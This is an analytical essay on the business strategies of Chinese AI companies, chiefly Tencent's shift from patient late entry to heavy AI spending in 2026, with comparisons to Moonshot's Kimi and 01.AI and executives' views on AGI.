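At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If Artificial Analysis calculated the index the same way on both dates, the top closed models had pulled well ahead of Kimi within six weeks.

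A start-up can come within a few months of the frontier. 01.AI did roughly that with Yi-Lightning in 2024, but repeating it with every new generation is harder. Open-weight models as a group have done this. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek-V3 at 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

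But the best open model has not always come from the same company. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi when it appeared, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Such changes matter less to 01.AI, which can switch to whichever model is best, than to Moonshot's investors, who need Moonshot to keep producing it.

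Some clients also can't run the best model. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. A company that wanted it on its own premises would need at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. For many of 01.AI's customers, a smaller model that is a few months older may be the better purchase.

None of this shows that Moonshot makes money, because a valuation reflects only what investors expect it to earn. Its prices are encouraging, since it charges $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 but about 70 times what 01.AI charged for Yi-Lightning. Lee was right that a model of a given quality soon becomes cheap, but a company with a better model can charge a high price again. Moonshot has to use that income to pay for serving a very large model and training its successor, and it now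 competes with other companies that host the weights it released. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term future of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one".

In July 2026 Lee said that only a few companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could still justify building models from scratch. Moonshot's $1.2 billion was less than a fifth of what ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on large models in 2025 alone. So a company can evidently build a model near the frontier without unlimited funds, but whether it can justify the expense depends partly on whom it has to persuade.

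Lee underestimated how long investors would back a company that lost many times its revenue. Zhipu's loss was about ten times its revenue when it went public, yet anyone who bought its shares at the issue price and sold them in July made a large gain. Juro Osawa of The Information saw the same weakness in Zhipu's and MiniMax's filings that Lee had pointed to, which was that neither company had an older, profitable business.

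It is much less clear that 01.AI could have done what Moonshot did. At the end of 2024 it had a competitive model, Alibaba as an investor and a famous founder. The Hong Kong market opened to companies like it only a year after Lee stopped, so 01.AI would have had to pay for perhaps one more year of training. That would have cost $35 million for 2,000 rented GPUs or, for giant models, the $200 million or more that Lee had estimated.

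01.AI may have had little cash, judging by a remark in Lee's staff speech. He said that at the company's lowest point, around the end of 2024, a friend advised him to cut the staff to ten and live off the money in the bank for more than ten years. If each employee cost about 1 million yuan a year, ten people would cost 120 million yuan ($17 million) over 12 years, enough to rent 2,000 GPUs for about six months. The friend may have been speaking loosely, and 01.AI may have had far more.

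Lee could also have tried to raise more. Zhipu raised 4.8 billion yuan in 93 days at about that time, according to zhangxinyue, so investors were still funding start-ups that trained models. All four tigers that kept training were still doing so in mid-2026, but they may have continued because they already had the money or could count on getting it. If so, their survival is weak evidence that 01.AI could have kept training too. 01.AI had raised outside money less often than the others, according to 宋思杭.

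## Tencent's argument that being early matters little, 2023 to 2025

Tencent could always pay for another year of training. In the first quarter of 2023, it made a profit of 25.8 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion. But that May, Pony Ma had to explain to shareholders why the company still had no chatbot, two months after Baidu had launched Ernie Bot.

### The light bulb

Ma answered with his remark that getting the light bulb a month sooner had made little difference in the long run. According to Li Dan (2023), in *Pony Ma*, he said Tencent had first taken AI for the kind of opportunity the internet industry gets once a decade, but the more its managers thought about it, the more it looked like one that comes every few hundred years, as electricity had. He said companies needed a solid base of algorithms, computing power and data and, above all, places to use them. He thought many were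 hurrying in order to lift their share prices.

Ma's patience did not come from doubt about AI, since someone who expects a technology to develop over decades has good reason not to worry about a month's delay. He was also not arguing against training models, because a company needs algorithms, computing power and data to train one. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the same week that the firm was scaling up its training and collecting data from across the internet.

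The comparison is weaker as advice to a company than as history. Electric light spread regardless of who was first, but an individual bulb maker could still fail. Households can also switch makers easily, because any bulb that fits the socket will work. Much of the dispute about Tencent's timing is about whether people switch AI assistants as easily.

### Late to release, early to start

Tencent released Hunyuan in September 2023, about half a year after Ernie Bot, and called it a half-finished product, according to *“生死存亡”的腾讯，让马化腾笑不出来了* (金错刀, 2026). But China's rules on generative AI had taken effect only on 15 August 2023, and regulators had cleared Baidu and several other companies to offer chatbots to the general public only in the few weeks before Hunyuan appeared, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. Counted from that clearance, Tencent was roughly a month late, a delay Ma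 had called unimportant. Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, told CNBC that American chip restrictions would slow development, so Tencent may not have chosen all of the delay.

Tencent had begun work much earlier. Liu Yuhong, who led the Hunyuan team, told 极客公园 (2024) that the company was calm on the outside and tense on the inside. The project had started around the time of GPT-3.5, and Tencent had been building large models for advertising since 2021. Liu's team decided from the start to train Hunyuan from scratch and never considered building on an open model.

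The team spent much of 2023 serving other parts of Tencent. More than 300 internal businesses were using Hunyuan at the start of 2024 and more than 600 by May, according to KrASIA's *Tencent unveils AI upgrades to keep pace with tech rivals*. That summer Liu put the number at nearly 700, of which about 70% used the standard model and the rest needed some fine-tuning. Tencent was also making money from AI without a popular chatbot. TMTPost's *Tencent Eyes Revenue Boost as Ad to be the First Beneficiary* reports that Lau said after the results for late 2023 that AI was already raising revenue. The effect was most visible in advertising, he said, where AI chose advertisements more accurately and more people clicked on them. Waiting does less harm to a company in that position than to Baidu, because AI answers directly threatened Baidu's main business.

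In January 2024 Ma told staff that Tencent had caught up with the first tier, or was "at least" not too far behind. According to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat catching up in AI* (2024), he predicted that no massive AI-native application would appear within one or two years, and wanted Hunyuan built into existing products first. That forecast gave Tencent little reason to rush out such an application.

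The forecast was wrong. ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million weekly users in the second week of December 2025, according to QuestMobile figures in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* (Sun, 2026). Tencent's chatbot app, Yuanbao, came out on 30 May 2024, 14 months after Ernie Bot.

### Why Tong was not in a hurry

Tong gave a more practical reason for patience. He was not worried about missed opportunities at the end of 2023 because many businesses were interested in AI but very few were using it, and nobody had yet divided up the market, according to Cui's *Steadfast in the AI boom, Tencent shows patience and poise*. His division put 70% of its resources into work that already earned money, 20% into technology it could sell in two or three years, and 10% into early research.

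Tong developed the point in his keynote at a Tencent conference in Shenzhen in September 2024. He said company heads had at first expected too much of large models and had too little patience for long-term investment. Ordinary firms could not realistically expect large changes quickly, he said, and would do better to cut costs in their existing work. Two days later Zhitong's *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2024), which uses the Mandarin form of his name, quoted him saying that wasteful competition in models had to give way to "normal business logic". He warned against overestimating progress in the short term and underestimating it in the long term.

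Tong was probably right about business customers. Robin Li was still complaining two years later that companies were adopting AI slowly. If most customers haven't started buying, a late seller has lost few of them. But we can infer little from this about consumers, who could download a chatbot in a minute and were already doing so.

### DeepSeek in Yuanbao

By 金错刀's count, Yuanbao had 2.75 million monthly users in January 2025 and ranked ninth among Chinese AI apps. Tencent then added DeepSeek's model to the app, and Yuanbao briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China, according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). Tencent also used DeepSeek's model to build a virtual coach for players of the shooting game Peacekeeper Elite.

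Ma called this a "dual-core" strategy and compared it with Tencent's games business, which publishes some games it develops and some it licenses. Using a good open model makes sense for a company whose strength is its existing apps. In *Tencent’s AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches*, aiproem describes the strategy as capturing value in distribution while start-ups do the frontier work, and considers Tencent the most open-minded of the big firms about this approach. The strategy also fits another of Ma's remarks at the 2023 meeting, that a good company doesn't waste energy chasing a share of fields where others are more expert.

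Tencent stayed in that field, though. For 2025, it planned capital expenditure of more than $10 billion, a low-teens percentage of revenue. In May it created separate departments for language models and for multimodal models, which also handle images and sound, according to the business school IMD. Ma said existing revenue would help absorb the extra cost (Zhang, 2025, *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases*).

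By September, Tong was saying that Yuanbao ranked among China's top three AI apps by daily users. It was receiving as many questions in a day as it had in a month at the start of the year, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2025). That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, from a low base.

### What has to be true for waiting to work

Neither Ma nor Tong set out the timing claim step by step. Their statements, together with Tencent's habits, suggest that it rests on these premises:

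- A given level of capability gets cheaper, so a firm that waits pays less for it.
- People stay with the services they already use, so Tencent keeps its own users while it waits.
- A late entrant with WeChat's reach can catch up.

The fall in prices is the best supported of these. In his keynote, Tong said that models had already become very cheap to use, and credited the "hundred-model war" and the spread of open models. So Tencent could wait for low prices only because other companies were racing.

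Tencent also saved only part of the money that waiting could have saved. It trained Hunyuan from the beginning, when training was more expensive, and held back mainly the consumer product. It avoided the cost of answering free users' questions and the embarrassment of a poor first version. But it still bore most of the expense of being early, even though it was late to consumer chatbots.

Tencent's argument that being early matters little holds only if people switch chatbots more readily than messaging apps. If they were as loyal to AI assistants as they are to WeChat, those who started with Doubao would stay with it, and Tencent couldn't catch up however large WeChat is. It is quite possible that people are less loyal to chatbots, since leaving WeChat means persuading friends and family to leave too, while changing chatbots takes a few taps. But in that case, any users Tencent wins late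 could leave just as easily.

### Where Tencent had come from behind

Tencent's managers had reason to believe they could catch up. Sun quotes the investor Zhu Xiaohu as saying that in 20 years Tencent had never burned money as an early entrant in a new market. He said it waited until the market was clear, then used small product improvements and its enormous traffic to climb from fifth or sixth place to first. Goldman Sachs analysts described much the same pattern in March 2025 and attributed it to WeChat.

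Mobile payment is the best example. Alibaba's Alipay was well established when Tencent added payments to WeChat. Tencent then let people send each other money in digital versions of the red envelopes that Chinese families exchange at New Year. Recipients had a reason to set up a WeChat wallet, and could then send envelopes to other people. By January 2024 Tencent's share was so large that Ma described payments as the only area where the company had been required to reduce its share, according to Wallstreetcn's *Ma Huateng* (2024).

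Short video is a more mixed case. Tencent failed with several separate apps, one of which it relaunched repeatedly. In 2020 it started Video Accounts inside WeChat, which gave it a foothold. Ma said the difference was that Tencent had stopped copying others and built short video around people's social connections.

In both cases the product worked because WeChat supplied a list of the user's contacts. Where that list mattered less, Tencent's record was worse. 金错刀 credits Tencent with late successes in messaging, payments, long video, music and Video Accounts, but also cites a 2018 essay that described Tencent as losing in search, microblogs, e-commerce, news feeds, short video and cloud computing, so the successes alone make a late start look safer than it was.

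An AI assistant looks more like search than payments, because it answers a question just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one. WeChat can still help, since Yuanbao can draw on articles published there. Liu was pleased to hear that it had found good ones that readers had forgotten. Tencent can also keep rivals out. When ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant could operate other apps, WeChat quickly restricted it, according to Sun.

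Tencent also found it hard to use its reach. It first offered its assistant as a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. Liu said that incoming chats kept interrupting people's conversations with the assistant, so the team built a separate app. That moved the assistant away from WeChat's billion users. Liu added that the WeChat team was very cautious because any small change could affect more than a hundred million people.

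### What a year's wait saves and costs

The timing claim depends on whether a firm saves more by waiting than it loses when users settle on a rival's assistant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good enough model costs 1 billion yuan to build today and 100 million in a year, so waiting a year saves 900 million. Launching today would win the firm 50 million users, each bringing in 100 yuan of profit over the years they stayed. If the firm waits, it wins all of these users except those who have settled on a rival's assistant. It loses no income from the missed year itself, because the assistant is free in its first year.

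| Users who have settled on a rival after a year | Profit lost (yuan) | Result of waiting (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 million | 650 million better off |
| 18% | 900 million | No difference |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion worse off |

Once costs are falling fast, an even faster fall hardly changes the answer. If they fell a hundredfold, the saving from waiting would rise only from 900 million to 990 million yuan, because a firm can't save more than the model costs. Users' habits can change the result by as much as 5 billion. The value of each user matters as much as the number who settle elsewhere. At 15 yuan each, 50 million users would be worth 750 million, less than the saving, so waiting would pay even if they all stayed with the rival.

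The length of the wait matters too. If costs fall tenfold over a year at a steady rate, a firm that waits one month saves about 175 million yuan. If 18% of users settle elsewhere over the year at an even pace, 1.5% do so in a month, which costs the firm 75 million. A month's delay leaves it about 100 million yuan better off, though a year's delay gains it nothing on the same assumptions. Yuanbao's 14-month delay is much harder to justify on those assumptions.

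### Whether habits had formed

Sun argues that users had already begun to form habits, and that by the time Tencent had slowly polished its product, they might have grown used to a competitor's. Early leaders would also get more users and more data, use the data to improve their models, and attract still more users.

Events in 2025 support her only in part, because people were still willing to try another assistant. DeepSeek was not one of the early chatbots and had no app like WeChat to promote it, yet by December it had 82 million weekly users, second only to Doubao. Alibaba's Qianwen app, new at the end of the year, was already catching up with Yuanbao. Yuanbao itself went from 2.75 million monthly users in January to 20.8 million weekly users in December, so its monthly total must have grown at least sevenfold.

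But fewer users moved to Tencent's Yuanbao than the company's claim about timing implied. A year and a half after Yuanbao's launch, Doubao had more than seven times as many weekly users. The gap counts against the belief that WeChat's reach would be enough to win users. It doesn't prove that habit kept them on Doubao, which may simply have been better or more heavily advertised. Yuanbao's one sudden rise came when Tencent added a model that people had already heard of, and any rival could add the same one.

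The argument about data is weaker in Tencent's case than in most. Liu said that fine-tuning for Tencent's own businesses, such as the meeting summaries in its video-conferencing service, had fed back into the main model. Hundreds of internal customers can teach a team a lot about what goes wrong at work, though probably less about what people ask a chatbot outside work.

### What a late team has to learn for itself

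Liu's account suggests that latecomers need to do more than read about the methods that worked. He said his team had to run its own experiments even when following a path that OpenAI had partly disclosed, for instance to find the best mix of Chinese and English text. He thought a team that skipped the earlier stages and copied GPT-4o directly would probably fail.

This is a strong objection to delaying training, which Tencent largely avoided by starting early, but a weaker one to releasing late. Liu also said that a follower might cover in half a year what had taken the leader three years, because it knew where the path led. He compared catching up to putting up a building at a floor a day, which is fast but still means building the lower floors.

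In mid-2024 Liu said he had predicted a year and a half earlier that the models of China's big firms would be about equally good within a year, and he thought events had proved him right. That September the testing firm SuperCLUE ranked a version of Tencent's Hunyuan model first in China, which gave his claim some support. Five months later Tencent had changed its plans and was putting DeepSeek's model into its own chatbot. Liu's prediction had covered only the big firms, and DeepSeek was not one of them.

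Talent is harder to acquire late, because strong researchers like to work where the best models are. Sun thinks Tencent's habit of putting current business first made it unattractive to people who needed years of support. To address this, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who has been its chief AI scientist since December 2025, according to Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*. KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* reports that Tencent also recruited several people from ByteDance's model teams.

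A company with Tencent's profits can make up for a late start in this way, although it pays more and its new hires need time. They also need computing power, which Ma listed in 2023 among the things to build first. In January 2026 he named AI infrastructure as Tencent's weak spot.

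## Tencent's change of course in 2026

In December 2025, Tencent gave Yao Shunyu, who was 28, much of the control over AI that had been spread across its businesses. He took charge of the AI infrastructure and language-model teams and reported directly to Martin Lau, according to 凤凰AI研究院 (2026), in *大喊“生死存亡”，马化腾终于坐不住了*. At about the same time, Tencent set up three departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing. Sun explains that they took over resources scattered among units such as WeChat, games and cloud. In March 2026, Tencent closed its ten-year-old AI Lab and merged it into the Hunyuan organisation, as 龚正 (2026) recounts in *马化腾第四次改腾讯AI航道*.

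### The giveaway and the leaking boat

On 26 January 2026, Pony Ma told staff that Tencent had moved slowly and that AI was its only business line worth heavy spending. He was not yet urging the company to rush, and *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了* (何畅, 2026) quotes him saying in the same month that every company has its own constitution and that Tencent's style was to advance steadily.

Tencent then used cash gifts to attract the users it had missed. From 1 February it gave away 1 billion yuan in random amounts inside Yuanbao, hoping to repeat the success of WeChat's red envelopes. Yuanbao peaked at 50 million daily users on 16 February, by which point Tencent had spent about 20 yuan for each of them. ByteDance's Doubao passed 100 million the same day. When the promotions ended, several of the chatbots lost users. People who had collected cash from Yuanbao had little reason to keep using it, unlike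 those who had received WeChat's envelopes.

Investors first reacted badly to the cost of AI in March. Lau disclosed that Tencent had put 18 billion yuan into new AI products in 2025 and planned to at least double that in 2026. Capital expenditure in 2025 had been about 79 billion yuan, less than Tencent had planned, because it could not buy enough advanced chips. The next day Tencent's shares had their largest fall in almost a year.

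At the shareholders' meeting on 13 May, an investor asked Ma whether Tencent had fallen behind in AI. Ma answered that a year earlier the company had thought it was aboard the boat, then discovered that the boat leaked. He said Tencent was now standing on board but couldn't sit down yet, and he wanted the boat to go faster. He didn't explain what the leak was, but he may have meant Yuanbao's reliance on DeepSeek's model.

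### Hy3 and Hy4

In February, Yao's team rebuilt the infrastructure for training Hunyuan, and Tencent then released a major version about every two months. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) lists a preview of Hy3 in late April, the full Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November.

Hy4 has the same number of parameters as its preview, but Tencent gave it more pretraining and post-training and taught it to interpret images. In Tencent's own tests, the share of answers containing made-up facts fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). On 6 November, Hy4 ranked first among both Chinese models and open-weight models on Agent Arena, the leaderboard based on how agents perform in real sessions. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had topped the open-weight ranking around the time Moonshot released its weights in early November, so Hy4's lead can't have been very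 secure.

Hunyuan had also led a Chinese ranking in 2024, months before Tencent turned to DeepSeek. Four releases in seven months are better evidence of recovery than one leaderboard position, because they suggest the team can keep improving its models.

On 16 November Tencent added Hy4 flash, a smaller model that activates 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters for each token. By Tencent's internal measure, a task costs a twentieth as much on Hy4 flash as on Hy4. Two days later, Lau said the next large version may take longer because new American rules restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

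### The November staff talk

Tencent's managers speak to the whole staff every year on 11 November, the company's anniversary. In the 2026 livestream, Ma told them that the wave had already arrived and was swallowing hills in the distance. He said that they could not sit and admire it but had to find high ground, move supplies and get on the ships, and he admitted that it was already "a bit late" (Securities Times, 2026, *马化腾：要找高地、搬物资、上船*). He also said that Tencent was running an asset-heavy business for the first time, and Robin Li said much the same of Baidu six days later.

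On 16 November Tencent published notes from the talk, which DoNews (2026) reprinted in *腾讯总办号召 AI 时代再创业*. The executives called embracing AI "a matter of survival" and said every core business had to start again as if it were a new company, with small teams, faster decisions and fewer managers.

By then a rumour had spread that Tencent would dismiss half its staff. It came from a comparison of half the staff to an army, which would hold the existing businesses and use AI to run them more efficiently, and the other half to a navy, which would build new AI products. 赵子坤 (2026) reports in *腾讯不养闲人* that many employees took this to mean that half the army would join the navy and Tencent did not want the rest. Zhang Jun, Tencent's public relations director, called the claim "a complete misunderstanding and rumor", according to Yicai Global's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind,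 Tencent Execs Say*.

The staff figures don't suggest mass layoffs either. Tencent had 119,398 employees at the end of September, 3.8% more than a year earlier. Its pay bill rose by only 0.6%, so average pay fell by about 3%, even though AI specialists are expensive to hire.

Employees still had reason to worry about their jobs. 赵子坤 found that many departments had already reorganised in early September and given staff a two-month buffer, and that people were waiting to hear what came next. 监正 (2026) reports in *腾讯拒绝硅谷式裁员，选择了一条更难走的路* that Tencent's games division had abolished two grades of manager. On the results call a week after the talk, Lau said that ideally Tencent would run its existing businesses with fewer people and move the rest into new businesses.

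### What the change cost

Tencent's results announcement for the third quarter and 卫夕指北's record of the earlier quarters show how quickly the spending grew. The figures are in billions of yuan.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 13.0 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Operating loss on new AI products | about 4.5 | 8.8 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Cash minus debt, end of quarter | 102.4 | 146.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |

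Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), equal to 39% of revenue and 527% higher than a year earlier. The 527% figure exaggerates the change because Tencent had spent unusually little in the third quarter of 2025. Its spending was roughly four times the quarterly average for 2025.

Tencent's new AI products are mainly the Hy models, Yuanbao, the office agent WorkBuddy, the coding tool CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without these products it would have risen 8% to 83.3 billion, so the loss on them was 15.2 billion. The same figures imply an estimated loss of 4.5 billion a year earlier.

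Little of that loss came from serving users. 卫夕指北 points out that the new products reduced gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) by only about 2 billion yuan. Most of the other 13 billion went on research and development. Tencent's total research spending rose 42% on the year, while its marketing spending rose 6%. The company had spent heavily in February to attract chatbot users, but the loss now came mainly from building models and products.

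Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus 13.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and minus 69.1 billion in the third. 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) explains that Tencent had paid in advance for large amounts of computing. Without those payments, third-quarter free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan. The prepayments must therefore have come to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's total adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

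Tencent could afford this change of course. Its shares in listed companies were worth 505 billion yuan, and it still made large profits from games and advertising. But in six months it had gone from 147 billion yuan of net cash to net debt, and it was buying back far fewer of its own shares.

James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, told analysts that the prepayments would decline because Tencent had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Payments for capital expenditure were 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. They would fluctuate around their peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Lau expected much better financial results from 2028, when Tencent could use what it had built without buying so much more.

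Tencent's shares closed at HK$372.80 on 18 November, their lowest of the year, and its market value had dropped 37% since January, according to 乐天's *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (2026). 乐天 blames the cost of AI for much of the decline. Other investors may have sold because they thought Tencent was behind, a complaint that a Chinese bank analyst quoted by 凤凰AI研究院 made about the leading internet companies listed in Hong Kong. The share price can't show whether investors thought Tencent was spending too much or had started too late.

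### Yuanbao shrinks and WorkBuddy grows

Yuanbao had 37.3 million monthly users in September, a quarter fewer than in June, while Doubao had 419 million. Yuanbao's users also opened the app about half as often as Doubao's did. In November Lau conceded that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected. The company had cut spending on it sharply and no longer aimed for the largest possible audience.

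WorkBuddy did much better. Employees had developed it on their own initiative, according to 监正, and Tencent launched it in March. By August it was reportedly one of the company's highest priorities and was getting more advertising and computing power (TechNode, *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority*, 2026). By early November it had more than 10 million daily users and was processing over 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent believes no other AI application in China uses as many tokens.

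These numbers imply about 10 million tokens per user per day, more than anyone types or reads. An agent has to process its instructions, files and earlier steps repeatedly as it works, so one request can use a very large number of tokens.

Lau said that WorkBuddy's revenue over the previous seven days would come to more than $500 million a year at the same rate, which is about 3.3 billion yuan, or 9 million a day. Tencent was therefore collecting roughly 0.09 yuan per million tokens, less than a tenth of what 01.AI had charged for Yi-Lightning two years earlier. A free WorkBuddy offer that ended on 15 November partly explains the low figure, but token use is still a poor guide to how much money WorkBuddy makes.

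The revenue figure has weaknesses too. It covers seven days soon after the release of Hy4 and around the end of the free offer, when more people than usual may have paid. It is also gross revenue, before Tencent pays the makers of other models WorkBuddy uses. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost every open-weight model in China, but did not say how much it paid their makers. At $500 million a year, WorkBuddy would bring in about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, while Tencent's new AI products together were losing 15.2 billion.

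Lau explained why Tencent, after years of caution, now thought it could sell software to Chinese businesses. Customers can't easily pirate an AI service because it runs on the supplier's computers. They can also pay by use, and Lau said some users were spending up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. He compared this with online games, where selling virtual items let keen players spend far more than they would on a fixed subscription. When an analyst asked whether cheap models such as Hy4 flash would lower the average price, he replied that cheap models attract customers, while the money comes from strong ones.

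Xiaowei is at a much earlier stage. It had 30 million daily users in November, about 2% of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly users, because Tencent was still testing it with only some WeChat users. It could matter more than WorkBuddy, since it is inside the app people already use for messages, payments and shopping. Lau said opening it to everyone would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had cost earlier in the year.

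Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35% year on year in the third quarter, up from 21% in the second, thanks to WorkBuddy, model access and processor rentals. In August the company had told analysts that it would not resell its computing power, even though it could make more than 30% by doing so, but three months later it was renting some out. Renting also lets Tencent earn money from its data centres if its own applications need less computing power than it has bought.

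### What Tencent gave up

In 2023, Ma used the light bulb to argue that a short delay mattered little. In the November notes, the executives wrote that a company that doesn't invest now may not get the chance to take part later.

Tencent's budget is stronger evidence of the change than its language. The executives acknowledged in the notes that prices were soaring because everyone was investing at once. Lau told analysts that equipment would stay expensive in 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028, and that the same amount of computing power was producing twice as much every year. Ma's old argument would strongly favor waiting under these conditions. If Tencent spends 65 billion yuan a quarter in 2027 and prices then fall by a third, waiting a year would have saved it about 87 billion yuan. Buying at the higher price makes sense only if Tencent thinks it would lose more than that by waiting.

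But the executives still compared AI to electricity. They wrote in the notes that AI applications had barely begun, as in early industrialisation, when people had just learned to use electricity for lighting and did not yet have appliances or electric factories. They expected the larger uses to come in production.

Ma had drawn the opposite lesson from a very similar comparison. If the important applications are still to come, a company that is late today has missed little. The executives said they were hurrying because AI can now grow exponentially within a short time and quickly overturn established businesses, but they did not name any Tencent business that AI had overturned. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% in the third quarter and its domestic games revenue rose 11%. The threat to Tencent's survival was still a forecast, though the fall in Baidu's advertising shows why Ma might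 take it seriously.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if companies have to secure computing power before they need it for applications. A company can wait until next year to start a new application, but by then others may have signed contracts for the available processors. Tencent's experience in 2025, when it had the money for chips but couldn't buy enough, supports this reading.

Tencent has kept some of its old patience in developing Xiaowei. Lau said that the company had deliberately made Xiaowei less capable than Meta's assistant Muse so that it would be cheap enough to offer to all WeChat users. He expected it to match Muse in a year or 18 months as computing became more efficient. Tencent made the same bet on falling costs in 2023, but it now applies that bet to one product rather than to the company's investment.

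Tencent also still wants a return on its money. In the notes, the executives promised to weigh spending against the value it created, and said the return could come from new AI businesses or from improvements to existing ones. Returns from improvements are hard to check, since Tencent could credit AI with almost any growth in games or advertising. Lau was more specific about WeChat, which he said earns hundreds of billions of yuan a year. He said an extra 10% or 20% would be substantial, and that Tencent should know within six to 12 months whether AI can deliver it. If WeChat earns 300 billion yuan a year, an extra 20% would be 60 billion yuan of revenue, about what the new AI products would lose in a year at their third-quarter rate.

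### Whether waiting was a mistake

龚正 argues that Ma was right to expect models to prove their worth in use but wrong about how much time Tencent had. In his view, users and developers settle on a product soon after a new market opens. Tencent missed that period, and its usual methods for attracting users did not work afterwards because people choose an AI product for what it can do. Yuanbao's decline after the giveaway fits this account well.

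Alibaba launched its Qwen app at the end of 2025, about a year and a half after Yuanbao's launch. By September 2026 it had 158 million monthly users, more than four times as many as Yuanbao, so Yuanbao can't have failed just because it was late. As Sun describes, Alibaba had connected its assistant to shopping, payments and other services. This gave people more reasons to use it. Tencent had kept Yuanbao in a separate app, away from most of what people do in WeChat.

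It is also unclear whether an earlier effort would have paid for itself. Tencent lost 34.5 billion yuan on new AI products in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of 46 billion a year, compared with the 18 billion it put into them in 2025. Spending at the 2026 rate a year earlier would have cost another 28 billion. If this had won Tencent 382 million more users, enough to match Doubao, each would have had to bring in about 73 yuan of profit over the years to cover the extra spending. Tencent would have won far fewer users, so each would have had to bring in more. The calculation leaves out what Tencent would have learned about building models, which may have been worth more than the users.

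The better argument against waiting is about infrastructure. Sun compares AI to a high-speed railway, which a country has to start building long before anyone needs to travel on it. Tencent is now building in a hurry while prices are high. It might have paid less if it had ordered more in 2023 and 2024, although chip restrictions would have limited what it could buy.

Those who think Tencent caught up point to WorkBuddy and the rebuilt Hunyuan team. Lau said the team had started from nothing and reached the top tier in China in under a year, and that WorkBuddy had been unknown six or seven months earlier. This supports much of what Liu Yuhong, the former head of Hunyuan, said in 2024 about followers moving faster than leaders. Dowson Tong also seems to have been right that businesses had hardly begun to choose AI suppliers at the end of 2023, since Tencent could still enter that market in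 2026 and lead it within months.

Tencent did not claim to have caught up with the best models in the world, which is a higher bar than catching up with other Chinese companies. WorkBuddy succeeded partly by offering models from Tencent's competitors, so its growth is weaker evidence of Hy4's quality than the two announcements together suggest.

WorkBuddy's lead may not last either. On the evening Tencent published its results, ByteDance announced that its rival product for office work had passed 8 million daily users and that its annual recurring revenue from business customers had passed 2 billion yuan, according to 何畅. Tencent attracted most of WorkBuddy's users over eight months in which it often gave the product away. It has now begun to charge them, and it is not yet clear how many will stay.

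## What these executives said about AGI itself

Tencent's executives called AI a matter of survival in November 2026, but that doesn't imply a view on AGI, since AI well short of AGI could still take much of their business. Dowson Tong and Yao Shunyu of Tencent have spoken about AGI directly, as have Robin Li and Kai-Fu Lee. They gave different reasons for not racing towards it, and only some of those reasons would still hold if AGI arrived soon.

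### More than ten years away

At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 22 May 2024, Li said of AGI, "I think [it] is more than 10 years away," according to NBC Bay Area. He said many people were predicting it in two or five years. By AGI he meant a computer as smart as a person, or sometimes smarter. He said that the most powerful models were far from that, and that nobody knew how to get there.

In the same talk, he said he feared that AI was improving too slowly. According to Yicai's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says*, he thought that work on applications could drive innovation in foundation models.

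A company that shares Li's estimate has a reason not to race. If AGI can't arrive before 2034, a company that starts spending on it in 2024 must bear the cost for ten years, while its rivals have ten years to catch up. This reason would no longer apply if AGI arrived early.

### One model for everything

Eighteen months later Li had a different objection. In November 2025 Campbell asked him about American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs (Campbell 2026, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*). Li said mainstream Americans did see AI that way, with the state investing hugely to stay ahead of China. "For us, we care more about applications," he said, giving the example of factories that need to make goods cheaply and efficiently.

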